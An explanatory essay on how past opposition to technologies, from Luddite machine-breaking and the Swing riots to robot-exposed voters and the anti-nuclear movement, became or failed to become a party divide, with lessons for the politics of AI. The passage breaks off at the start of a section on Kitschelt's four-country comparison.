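# What past movements against technologies suggest about political polarization over AI

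## How a dispute over a technology becomes a lasting party divide

Technology opposition is organized effort to stop, slow or restrict a technology. Textile machines, nuclear power, genetically engineered crops, fluoridated drinking water and vaccines have all faced it, as artificial intelligence (AI) does now. Some of these disputes came to divide the parties' supporters, some never did, and in a few the sides changed. If a position on AI becomes part of one party's identity, AI bills that need votes from both parties will be harder to pass.

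Political scientists learned how issues come to divide parties mostly by studying race and abortion in the United States, and class and religion in Europe. They rarely studied technology. Their concepts apply to it reasonably well, but their findings about how quickly parties divide, and in what order events happen, come from issues many people felt very strongly about. Those findings may not hold for disputes over a machine or a power plant.

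### Dislike, partisan gap, salience and cleavage

Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries are worried about a new technology, and each country has two parties of equal size. In the first country, 61% of one party's supporters and 59% of the other's are worried. In the second, the figures are 80% and 40%. The partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of the two parties' supporters who hold a view, is 2 points in the first country and 40 in the second. So even widespread dislike of a technology doesn't show whether the parties will fight over it. In the first country, a politician from either party can promise restrictions and please most supporters. In the second, a politician from one of the parties who did so would go against 60% of their own supporters.

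Polarization is growth in a partisan gap, so a 40-point gap that has not changed for twenty years is a division but not polarization. Elite polarization is growth in the gap between politicians of different parties, which researchers often measure from legislative votes. Mass polarization is growth in the gap between those parties' voters, which they measure from surveys.

Salience is how much an issue affects people's votes. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is frightening and then vote entirely on taxes. Abortion in the United States illustrates how much opinion and salience can differ. About two-thirds of Americans support legal abortion in many or all circumstances, yet Cassese, Ondercin and Randall (2025) describe these supporters as having been a "frustrated majority" since 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. One explanation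 is that a minority with intense preferences can defeat a larger group that cares less.

A cleavage is a lasting political divide. Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair gave the concept three elements in 1990, and *Cleavage Formation in the Twenty-First Century* (Bornschier, Haffert and colleagues, 2024) starts from their definition. A cleavage has a social base, meaning that the two sides differ in class, education, religion or another social characteristic. It has an identity, meaning that people on each side think of themselves as a group. It also has organizations, such as parties, unions or churches, that keep mobilizing the group after the original dispute has died down. In *Cleavages, social and political*, Bartolini (2011) argues that cleavages last because people's social position, beliefs and behavior are closely connected. A union member who lives among other union members and thinks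 of himself as working class has several reasons to keep voting the same way, so losing one of them may not change his vote.

Few divides are cleavages in this sense. Marks et al. (2021), in *Cleavage Theory*, return to the upheavals that Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan identified in 1967 as the origin of Europe's party divides: the building of national states, the rise of Protestantism and the Industrial Revolution. Technology is on that list only because it changed how millions of people earned their living. The class divide that followed was between workers and owners, both of whom used the steam engine. Bartolini (2023), in *Cleavages and divides in voting and political theory*, complains that scholars now use the word too broadly, and sorts weaker kinds of division into seven types. By the strict standard, even the 40-point gap in the example is not a cleavage if worried and unworried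 people hold the same kinds of jobs, feel no group loyalty and belong to no rival organizations.

### Politicians first, voters later

In the main account of how a party gap forms, politicians move first. Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, followed racial desegregation through American politics from 1945 to 1980 and called the process issue evolution. Most issues stay among the officials and specialists who deal with them, but occasionally politicians of the two parties take distinct positions on one. Voters must then notice the difference and care about it, or they will not change party over it. Once people with strong views on the issue have come to like one party more and the other less, the electorate starts to divide between the parties according to their views on it.

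Carmines and Stimson call a visible burst of such sorting a critical moment, and suspect that these moments are fairly common and often fade quickly. When one lasts, the gap keeps widening slowly for years as new voters replace old ones.

On race, the parties' positions in Congress began to shift before their supporters' views separated. In the late 1940s, Republicans in Congress had the more liberal record on race. In the 1958 elections, liberal Democrats took the seats of many racially liberal northern Republican senators, and Senate voting on race began to shift the next year. The public had not noticed by 1960. When interviewers asked that year which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 22.7% of respondents named the Democrats, 21.3% named the Republicans, and 55.9% saw no difference. The views of the two parties' supporters began to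 separate only in 1963, when the Kennedy administration took up the civil rights movement's program. The gap kept growing through the 1970s, although race was no longer prominent on the political agenda.

The statistical evidence is weaker than this account suggests. Carmines and Stimson tested whether earlier Senate votes improved predictions of the public's alignment beyond what its past alignment could predict. This tests timing, so it cannot rule out a third factor that moved senators first and voters later. They also had to estimate values for years without surveys, partly from respondents' memories of which party they used to support. When they reran the analysis on only the 13 changes between actual surveys, Senate votes alone accounted for 12% of the variation in the public's alignment, Senate and House votes together for 28%, and feelings toward the parties for 72%. The link from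 feelings to alignment therefore looks solid, while the link from Congress to the public depends heavily on a few large shifts that came in the expected order. Carmines and Stimson add that issue evolutions seem inevitable afterwards but are "almost unknowable" beforehand, which is a reason to doubt forecasts of AI politics based on their model.

Party cues connect politicians to voters by signaling where a party or its leader stands, and supporters may adopt that position as their own. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) reconsidered the influential model of this process that he had published twenty years earlier. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the model holds that people receive a political message if they pay attention, accept it if it suits their leanings, and answer pollsters from whatever considerations come to mind. People who ignore politics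 never receive the cue, so the gap between parties should be widest among the best informed, not the least informed as one would expect if partisan disagreement came from ignorance.

In 2007, for example, when George W. Bush was president, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the federal budget deficit an important problem. In 2011, under Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to do so. The difference was largest among well-informed people in both years, and it seems unlikely that they had all independently reasoned their way to a new view of public debt. Zaller finds stronger evidence in opinion on the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war as they heard many pro-war messages, while the best-informed liberals had begun to notice less prominent antiwar messages and turned against it.

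Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, reached a similar conclusion from panel data (repeated interviews with the same people). Some voters learned from campaign coverage where their party or candidate stood, and then often adopted that position. Lenz reanalyzed four cases in which earlier researchers thought campaigns had made voters weigh an issue more heavily, and found little sign of that effect. In *Follow the Leader?*, Lenz (2012) used data from several countries to argue more broadly that citizens often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's policy views.

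Zaller points out that the voters Lenz studied repeated their leaders' positions but gave them little weight when they voted, at least over the short periods and in the few cases Lenz could observe. When voters take their positions from party leaders, the gap between the two parties' voters may therefore be wide even though the issue hardly matters to them.

### Voters first, politicians later

Abortion is the hardest case for the view that politicians divide first and voters follow. Adams (1997), in *Abortion*, found that it fit this pattern, known as the issue evolution model, with Congress shifting before voters did. O'Brian (2019), in *Before Reagan*, found much of the later pattern already present in earlier surveys. By 1970 people who opposed abortion also tended to be conservative on civil rights, Vietnam and feminism, and by 1972 they leaned toward the Republican presidential candidate,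 even though the parties had not yet taken different positions on abortion. Racial conservatives and military hawks had joined the Republican coalition for other reasons, and once abortion became salient, Republican politicians had an incentive to adopt the position many of these voters already held. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, noted in its introduction to an interview with O'Brian that similar combinations of attitudes occur across the democratic world, which counts against the idea that American party leaders invented them.

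Zaller has moved partly in this direction. He now thinks that politicians often guess what voters will want at the next election and shape their cues accordingly. For example, President Kennedy told a journalist in 1963 that the United States had no hope of staying in Vietnam, but that he could not expect to win re-election if he let the Communists have it. Polls at the time did not show that voters were so strongly committed to keeping the Communists out. Zaller also now gives activists a much larger role. Groups that care intensely about one issue win a place in the coalition that nominates a party's candidates, as feminists did among the Democrats and religious conservatives among the Republicans. The party then takes a clear position on the issue, and supporters who joined for other reasons go along with it.

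*From Personal to Partisan*, a study of abortion votes in the California legislature, found that legislators split at first by religion, with Catholics in both parties opposed to abortion, and only gradually by party. It found little evidence that changes in their districts caused the shift, which suggests that legislators were not simply following their voters.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they explain different things. Overlaps in what voters already believe help explain which side a party takes, while the choices of politicians and activists help explain when the gap opens and how wide it gets. Leeper and Slothuus (2016) found that both voters' beliefs and party positions mattered in a Danish referendum on joining a new European institution. Party supporters who learned their party's position adopted it when it matched their existing leanings on Europe. Few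 people start with a settled opinion on a new technology, so cues from politicians and activists probably have more influence there than they had on abortion, though older attitudes to business, government or nature may determine which cues people accept.

A gap can also widen without anyone changing their opinion, if people switch parties. In the first country, say each party has 1,000 supporters, with 610 worried in the first party and 590 in the second. If 190 worried people move from the second party to the first, and 190 unworried people move the other way, the parties end up with 800 and 400 worried supporters. The split has gone from 61/59 to 80/40. On abortion, people changed both opinions and parties. Zaller cites panel research by Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman in which well-informed partisans who cared little about abortion tended to adopt their party's view, while among those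 who cared a lot, some changed their view and others changed party. He expects people who joined a party over an issue to be quicker to punish it for backing down, so a gap created by people switching parties is likely to last longer than one created by people following their party's cues.

### Issue ownership

Issue ownership is voters' settled belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. In *The Conceptualisation and Measurement of Issue Ownership*, Walgrave, Tresch and Lefevere (2015) distinguish competence (which party voters think would do the better job) from association (which party comes to mind when they hear of the issue). Pollsters mostly ask about competence.

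Americans usually associate the Republicans with national security and crime, and the Democrats with education and the environment. In *Partisan Priorities*, Egan (2013) found that neither party performs better or offers more popular policies on the issues it owns. Each party gives those issues priority in lawmaking and spending, and tends to be ideologically rigid about them. A party can own an issue even when the partisan gap on it is very small, since supporters of both parties can want clean rivers and agree on which party cares more about them. The effect of ownership on elections is uncertain. Some of the studies that Walgrave and colleagues reviewed found a direct effect on votes, while others found one only when the issue was also salient. Parties also often campaign on each other's issues.

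### How a divide fades or changes sides

Karol (2009), in *Party Position Change in American Politics*, treats a party as a coalition of groups with intense preferences, which politicians have to manage. Democrats and Republicans have changed sides on trade, civil rights, defense spending and fiscal policy, and Karol explains these changes mainly by which groups, if any, back a position on the issue. Sometimes a group already in the coalition changes its mind and the party follows. Sometimes the party takes a new position to bring in a new group, which is how Karol explains abortion and gun control. No organized group held either party to a position on defense spending or budget balance. In such cases, Karol argues, politicians have the most freedom and their positions can reverse quickly. An early partisan gap on a new technology may be similarly unstable until an organized group takes up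 the issue.

A party leader alone can change supporters' opinions. Donald Trump broke with Republican tradition on free trade, and Agadjanian (2020), in *Voters follow their leaders despite what other party elites say and do*, found that other party elites, such as members of Congress, had little influence on partisans' opinions compared with the leader. But whole parties rarely reverse their positions abruptly, according to Nivola's *This Too Shall Pass*, and when they do, the cause is typically a sudden shock, with Pearl Harbor as the clearest case.

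Even full cleavages, such as the old class and religious ones in Western Europe, have weakened dramatically, as Bornschier and colleagues note. Using surveys from France, Germany, Switzerland and Britain, they argue that a new cleavage has formed between the universalist values of the New Left and the particularist values of the Far Right. Voters move fairly freely between parties within an ideological bloc but seldom cross from one bloc to another. A dispute over a technology that lined up with such a divide could last a long time without acquiring a social base of its own.

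### Measuring a partisan gap

News that an issue is polarizing often rests on two polls a few months apart. The error on a gap is larger than the margin that pollsters print beside the national figure. If a share *p* of *n* respondents in a random sample hold a view, the sampling variance of that share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A gap is the difference between two such shares, and their variances add up:

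standard error of the gap = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

With 400 respondents per party and shares of 61% and 59%, the standard error of the gap is about 3.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of 6.8 points (1.96 times as large). That is twice the 3.4-point margin for the national figure from the same 800 people. If the measured gap is 2 points, the true gap could be anywhere from about 9 points in the same direction to 5 in the other, so the poll doesn't show which party's supporters are more worried. In the country with shares of 80% and 40%, the margin is 6.2 points, far smaller than the 40-point gap, so the parties clearly differ.

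Changes in the gap are harder still to measure, because both polls contain error. In the first country, the margin of error on a change from one poll of this size to another is 6.8 × √2, or about 9.6 points. If the measured gap rises from 2 points in spring to 9 in autumn, chance alone could account for the rise. Measuring a single gap to within 2 points would take roughly 4,600 respondents from each party. Weighting, which pollsters use to make a sample resemble the population, usually widens these margins, and a change in question wording adds error that the formula leaves out. Several polls that repeat the same question and move in the same direction are better evidence of polarization than one large change.

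## Workers against labor-saving machines, 1811 to 2016

### The Luddites

The Luddites were bands of English textile workers who raided workshops and mills in Nottinghamshire, Lancashire and the West Riding of Yorkshire between 1811 and 1816. They named themselves after Ned Ludd, a fictional young textile worker who supposedly smashed his knitting machines when his boss ordered him to work faster and make worse cloth. Nobody polled textile workers at the time, so historians infer what they thought of machines from their petitions and from what they chose to break.

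Workers first petitioned for higher wages, an end to the abuse of child labor and the right to form unions, and began breaking machines after those petitions failed, according to Nichols's *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, a sympathetic 2026 essay in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*. In Yorkshire they attacked gig mills and shearing frames, which finished woolen cloth without the skilled men who had done it by hand. Nottinghamshire knitters had worked on stocking frames for generations, and they often spared the frames of employers who paid the customary rates. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, whom Nichols quotes, called this "collective bargaining by riot". Workers who could not legally form a union damaged an employer's property to get better terms.

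This corrects the popular picture of the Luddites as enemies of all technology, but it can be overstated. Hand-loom weavers had good reason to object to the power loom on any terms. Their earnings fell to bare subsistence as it spread, according to research cited in *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018).

The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, a larger army than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808. In March 1812 Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act, which made destroying a stocking frame punishable by death. Lord Byron had spoken against it in the House of Lords. The next month, Luddites in Yorkshire shot and killed a mill owner, William Horsfall. The authorities hanged seventeen men after trials at York in January 1813, some for that murder and others for raids on mills and houses.

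### Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots

Farm laborers broke machines on a larger scale two decades later. The Captain Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. These machines separated grain from chaff, which laborers had done by hand for up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. The army restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the authorities carried out few of them.

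Historians have also blamed the riots on a poor harvest, the strained welfare system, the enclosure of common land and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the effect of the machines. They used court records and newspapers to count riots in 9,674 parishes in England and Wales, and located machines through advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and official farming surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of the others.

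The comparison doesn't prove that machines caused riots. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying them, and something else may have encouraged both machines and unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked at soil. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably, and British farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Clay thus affected where farmers bought machines, for reasons unrelated to how angry the laborers were. After adjusting for population density and several other differences, they found that a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil influenced riots only through machines, then:

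riots per recorded machine = 0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4

A direct comparison of parishes, with similar adjustments, gives only about 0.4.

The larger figure is too high to take literally, because most machines left no record. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had a published advertisement that mentioned one. If the records include about one machine in nine everywhere, each real machine would account for about 0.7 riots. The method would also fail if clay affected unrest other than through the machines. This seems unlikely, because parishes with more clay had similar poor relief, occupations and shares of land under cereals, and had seen about as much unrest before 1830. However, wheat-growing parishes may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

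Machines provoked less unrest where laborers could find other work. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which laborers had kept cows and sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive because they are simple correlations, without the soil test.

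The rioters may even have delayed mechanization. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports in its abstract that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The main text of the 2020 article does not repeat this finding. If the finding is correct, opposition to technology had a lasting effect without the help of any political party.

### Why machine breaking did not divide the parties

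Carmines and Stimson, in explaining how issues divide parties, assume that the people who care about an issue can vote, and most of these workers could not. Frey and colleagues note that property qualifications still kept most citizens from voting after the Reform Acts of 1832 and 1867. Neither the Whigs nor the Tories took up the cause of stopping machines. Earlier rulers had often banned labor-saving devices because they feared unrest, but British governments now consistently defended machinery, which they considered essential to the country's position in trade.

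Workers pursued their grievances in other ways. Parliament repealed the ban on unions in 1824, which gave workers a way to bargain without rioting, although it restricted unions again a year later. From 1838 the Chartists organized mass petitions demanding the vote for all men. The Factory Acts of 1833 and 1847 limited working hours, first mainly for children and then for women too. These campaigns were about pay, political rights and hours, and a worker could support all of them without wanting fewer machines. Factory reform also drew support from different parties. Richard Oastler and Lord Ashley, two of its leaders, were Tories, while John Fielden, who introduced the 1847 bill, was a Radical.

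Rising wages eventually weakened the case against machines. Between 1780 and 1840, according to estimates that Frey and colleagues collect, British output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 14%. From 1840 to 1900, real wages rose by 123%, faster than output per worker. By the time farm laborers gained the vote in 1884, more than fifty years after the Swing riots, it had become much harder to argue that machines kept workers poor. The class divide that formed was over who controlled the machines and how to share what they produced.

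### Robots and votes

The economist Wassily Leontief once suggested that farm mechanization might have gone differently if horses could have voted. Several researchers have studied how workers who competed with industrial robots in the 2000s and 2010s voted.

Frey and colleagues asked whether robots helped elect Donald Trump in 2016. They lacked local robot counts, so they estimated exposure to robots in 722 local labor markets. For each industry, they took the national increase in robots per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015 and weighted it by that industry's share of local jobs. A town that made cars would score high, because carmakers had bought many robots. They compared these scores with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

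The Republican share rose about 1.3 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots than in one at the 25th. But the more exposed counties were also more rural and less educated. Before any adjustment, one extra robot per thousand workers was associated with a Republican gain of 2.0 points. The estimate fell to 0.5 points when Frey and colleagues controlled for demographics, manufacturing, offshoring and Chinese imports, and compared counties only within the same state. When they based exposure on the industries each area had in 1980, to reduce the influence of recent local shocks, the estimate was 1.3 points.

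Using that last figure, they calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and so the presidency, if the increase in robot exposure had been 95% smaller. Her margin in Pennsylvania would have been 0.01% of the vote. The result depends heavily on the choice of estimate. With the estimate of 0.5, Clinton would have gained only Michigan, and Trump would still have won the election. A second test, based on robot adoption in Europe, was too imprecise to help once it included all the controls. The link between exposure and Republican gains is therefore more credible than the claim that robots decided the election.

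*We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) found a similar pattern in 83 elections across 14 Western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. The paper predicted robot adoption in each country from adoption in the others, so that a region's own politics could not be driving the measure. A one-standard-deviation increase in a region's exposure raised the radical right's vote by 1.8 percentage points, a substantial effect given its average share of 5.7%.

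They also examined the votes of about 98,000 people in the European Social Survey. A measure based on current jobs would miss someone who lost a factory job to a robot and now works as a janitor, so they used age, sex, education and region to estimate which job each person would probably have held in the early 1990s. They then calculated each person's exposure to automation by combining how easily machines could do that job with how quickly the country was adopting robots. People whose exposure was one standard deviation higher were 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right, or 1.3 points with a different measure of which jobs machines threaten.

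Education is the weak point in this evidence because it forms part of the exposure measure and may also affect votes through cultural attitudes. When Anelli and colleagues controlled for social class, basic values and views on gay rights, the effect shrank by about a quarter but remained clear. The version published two years later, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), reported that the result also held after controls for nativism, fear of losing status and globalization.

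Left parties gained nothing, although workers in jobs at risk tend to want more redistribution. Votes shifted from the pro-trade left and the liberal right to the protectionist right. Anelli and colleagues suggest that mainstream left parties had moved too close to the right on welfare to offer these voters much, and that weaker unions no longer connected them to the left. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig said he suspected that union decline was part of the explanation, but that the political realignment had many causes.

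### Why the campaigns were about trade and immigration

None of these parties became known for opposing robots. Trump "barely mentioned technology at all", according to Frey and colleagues, and promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs that machines had taken over long ago. Europe's radical right campaigned mostly on immigration, trade and national identity, although Anelli and colleagues note that economic nationalists also proposed taxing companies that adopt robots.

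Many Americans wanted more done about automation, but it was a minor issue in elections. In a 2017 Pew survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, even when the machines were better and cheaper. In a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work but able to work, 35% said that technology replacing jobs was a reason they were out of work, and 32% said the same of jobs moving overseas.

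Voters may have blamed foreigners because they did not know how many jobs machines were taking. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, tested this idea in three studies described in Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). When Zhang showed people evidence that automation threatened jobs more than trade or immigration did, their views on trade and immigration did not change. Anelli and colleagues cite research by Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik in which people favored trade protection even when they knew that technology had caused the job losses. A lack of information is therefore probably not the main reason.

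Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, offer better evidence for another explanation, that many people think governments can do little about automation. They compared the effects of robots and Chinese imports on turnout in American elections from 2000 to 2016. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced annual household income by similar amounts, $571 per adult for robots and $762 for imports. But the same increase in robot exposure cut growth in the number of presidential votes by about 1 percentage point over eight years, while import exposure had no clear effect. They estimate that robots kept about a million people from voting in each eight-year period.

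In a survey experiment, their respondents considered the two threats equally important, but saw layoffs caused by automation as more inevitable and thought the federal government less able to deal with them. People with that view have less reason to vote, and politicians have less reason to make promises to them. Chugunova and colleagues found that areas exposed to robots received fewer and cheaper campaign ads, and that those ads were more likely to discuss jobs lost to trade. Voters may also think governments are powerless over automation partly because no party has told them otherwise, and a clear message from a party might change their minds.

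These results also complicate the study of the 2016 election. If some people who would have voted Democratic stayed home, the Republican share would have risen in places with many robots even if nobody had switched parties. County vote shares cannot show whether voters stayed home or switched parties.

Foreign competition also gives politicians someone to blame. Wu's *Misattributed blame* describes populist leaders blaming immigrants and workers abroad for economic anxiety, and cites psychological research suggesting that blaming an outside group helps people regain a sense of control. Robots are harder to blame, since the company that bought them may be the town's largest employer. In an interview with Bocconi University, Colantone pointed out that imports had ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to be successful. A campaign against imports can therefore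 recruit local factory owners as well as workers, but the owners would probably oppose a campaign against robots.

### The Luddite name returns

The Luddites' modern admirers believe people can influence how employers use machines. Activists have looked back to the Luddites since the 1950s, according to Nichols, but the current revival is mostly a response to AI. In the 2023 book *Blood in the Machine*, the technology journalist Brian Merchant compared the Luddites' revolt with resistance to today's technology companies. Students at several American universities have founded Luddite clubs. After the Writers Guild of America's 2023 strike, which was partly about studios' use of AI, the filmmaker Alex Winter urged people worried about AI to become Luddites. Winter meant that they should learn how the technology works and fight over who benefits from it.

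Others still use the word as an insult. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called for a halt to building data centers. A *Washington Post* editorial argued that the idea would make the Luddites look good, and Sanders replied, "I am not a Luddite." Most of the admirers in Nichols's essay are writers, artists and activists on the left, so the revival is weak evidence about how either party's voters see AI. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) examined how likely American workers thought they were to lose their jobs to AI. It found no detectable partisan gap through 2025 and a gap of 4.2 points in the first quarter of 2026.

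## Nuclear power, 1970s to 2020s

The machine breakers had no vote and no party willing to take their side, whereas opponents of nuclear power could vote, sue and collect signatures. In West Germany, they helped found a party of their own. In the United States, Democrats were more sympathetic to them than Republicans were, but neither party made nuclear power central to its identity.

### From plant hearings to the ballot

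The first American objections were to particular plants. In the early 1960s, residents fought a reactor that Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, wanted to build at Bodega Head, close to the San Andreas fault. The company gave up in 1964. Local conditions predicted early protests well, according to case studies cited in Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). These conditions included whether a site already had polluting industry, how much money the community would get for hosting the plant, and how secretively officials had made their decision.

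The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw both jobs. Political scientists call such an arrangement a policy subsystem, meaning the committees, agencies, interest groups and habits of argument that surround one policy field. Before licensing a plant, the commission held a hearing where residents could intervene as formal parties and question the company's witnesses. Interveners rarely won outright, and Kitschelt found no case in the United States or West Germany in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a plant's license. But interveners could cause delay. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to weigh environmental damage properly, and licensing largely stopped for more than a year while the commission rewrote its rules.

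Hearings on individual plants did not let opponents challenge the country's use of nuclear power as a whole. In 1976 they put that question to voters, first in California. Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) describes how the state's Proposition 15 would have worked. Federal law capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million. Unless Congress lifted the cap within a year, California's existing plants would have had to cut their output to 60% of capacity. Two-thirds of the state legislature would also have had to determine that reactor safety systems had worked in realistic tests and that waste could be stored safely. Without those steps, nobody could have started a new plant after June 1979, and the existing ones would have closed in stages by 1987.

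A Nobel laureate, a local union president and the president of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, signed the voter guide's arguments for the measure. Utilities and reactor manufacturers had $7 million to spend against it, while its supporters had $1 million. On June 8, 67.5% of voters rejected it, according to the proposition summary kept by UC Law SF, a California law school. Pacific Gas and Electric concluded in *California's Proposition 15* that voters had found the measure too drastic. Arizona and Oregon voters rejected similar proposals that November, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 200* and *Oregon Measure 9*.

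The opponents got much of what they wanted anyway. A week before the vote, California's legislature passed three milder bills, which may have persuaded undecided voters that they could safely reject the initiative. The bills spared plants that were already running or largely built, but blocked new ones until the federal government met conditions that included demonstrating a way to dispose of high-level waste. No permanent federal repository for that waste has opened since.

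Utilities argued that federal law overrode, or preempted, state restrictions on new nuclear plants. The Atomic Energy Act reserves control of radiation hazards to the federal government but lets states regulate power companies for other purposes. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's waste law because the state had justified it on the economic grounds that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might become a very expensive mistake. Rhode Island had restricted new plants in 1974, and twelve more states followed it and California, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026). A main reason for the restrictions was the lack of a waste repository.

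### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partially melted down. It remains the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable health effects from the radiation. The NRC had taken over safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. A presidential commission under John Kemeny blamed poor operator training and criticized both the industry and the NRC for neglecting human error.

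The NRC then tightened operator training and emergency planning. According to its *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance*, it also placed at least two resident inspectors at every site and required immediate reporting of serious events. These rules made existing plants safer but did not stop the construction of new ones, which most of the movement wanted to end.

Public support for nuclear power fell sharply after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, then partly recovered. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that in Harris polls, Americans who favored building more plants outnumbered opponents by 26 points before the accident, 1 point just afterward, 19 points by August and 12 points in January 1980. Some of the shift had come earlier. In October 1978, Harris for the first time found a clear majority, 56% to 35%, against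 a plant in their own community. The accident hardly changed that figure, and the share calling plants "not so safe" rose only 2 points. In another poll, described in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42% said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and the same share said it had made no difference.

### Do accidents create movements?

The movement against nuclear power had already forced a vote in California and won state restrictions before the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident enlarged the movement. Protest grew strongly around Harrisburg, and almost 200,000 people rallied against nuclear power in New York in September 1979. But the share of Americans who sympathized with the movement rose by only 4 percentage points in the year that included the accident.

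The Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986, is a better test of whether accidents create movements, because radiation reached many countries at once. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak counted the protests reported in one national newspaper per country in West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Protest surged only in West Germany. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations, French protests grew slightly in number but not in attendance, and Dutch rallies attracted a few dozen people.

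When the Chernobyl accident happened, West Germans were already campaigning against a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. The campaign had drawn 80,000 people to a demonstration less than a month earlier. The Dutch movement had mostly disbanded after losing a campaign in 1981, and the government left it without an obvious target by postponing a decision on new reactors.

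Exposure may explain part of the difference, since average radiation doses were higher in West Germany and Switzerland than in France or the Netherlands. But Germans also demonstrated in large numbers at Brokdorf, in the lightly affected north, and parts of France recorded radiation up to 400 times the normal level. People could not see or feel radiation, so they depended on officials, journalists and activists to tell them how worried to be. A movement that is already organized when an accident happens can offer that guidance quickly.

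### What stopped American reactors

Orders for new reactors in the United States fell sharply before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although Gallup (2019) wrote that the accident effectively halted the expansion of nuclear power in the country. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, and they later canceled every reactor ordered after 1973. They had expected demand for electricity to keep growing by about 7% a year, but after the 1973 oil crisis it grew less than half as fast, while construction costs and interest rates rose. Utilities still finished many of the plants they had begun. Of the 94 reactors running in 2025, 44 started up in the 1980s, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025).

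The effects of the antinuclear movement and of rising costs are hard to separate completely, because each strengthened the other. Hearings and lawsuits delayed construction, which increased the interest utilities paid on their loans. Tighter safety rules also raised costs, and rising costs gave opponents an argument that appealed to people who were not afraid of radiation. Opposition probably ended some projects that were already in financial trouble. It is less likely to have caused the collapse in reactor orders, which was nationwide, including in places with little protest.

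By contrast, opponents clearly kept the Shoreham plant on Long Island from entering commercial operation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required evacuation plans for the area around each plant. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that its residents could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in planning. The utility agreed to close Shoreham in 1989, by which time the plant had cost about $6 billion.

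Experience abroad also suggests caution about crediting protest with nuclear power's slowdown. In 1974 Britain planned to get 43% of its electricity from nuclear power, but by 1988 it had reached only 19%. Its anti-nuclear movement was very weak, and the shortfall was mostly due to the industry's own problems. France had one of Europe's largest anti-nuclear movements in the 1970s but slightly exceeded its plan. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative study, likewise argues that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change nuclear policy.

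### Kitschelt's four countries

Kitschelt asked why movements with similar aims behaved so differently in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Kitschelt attributed the differences to the political opportunity structure, political scientists' term for the features of a state that help or hinder outsiders. *Political Process Approach* (Honda, 1997) summarizes its two parts.

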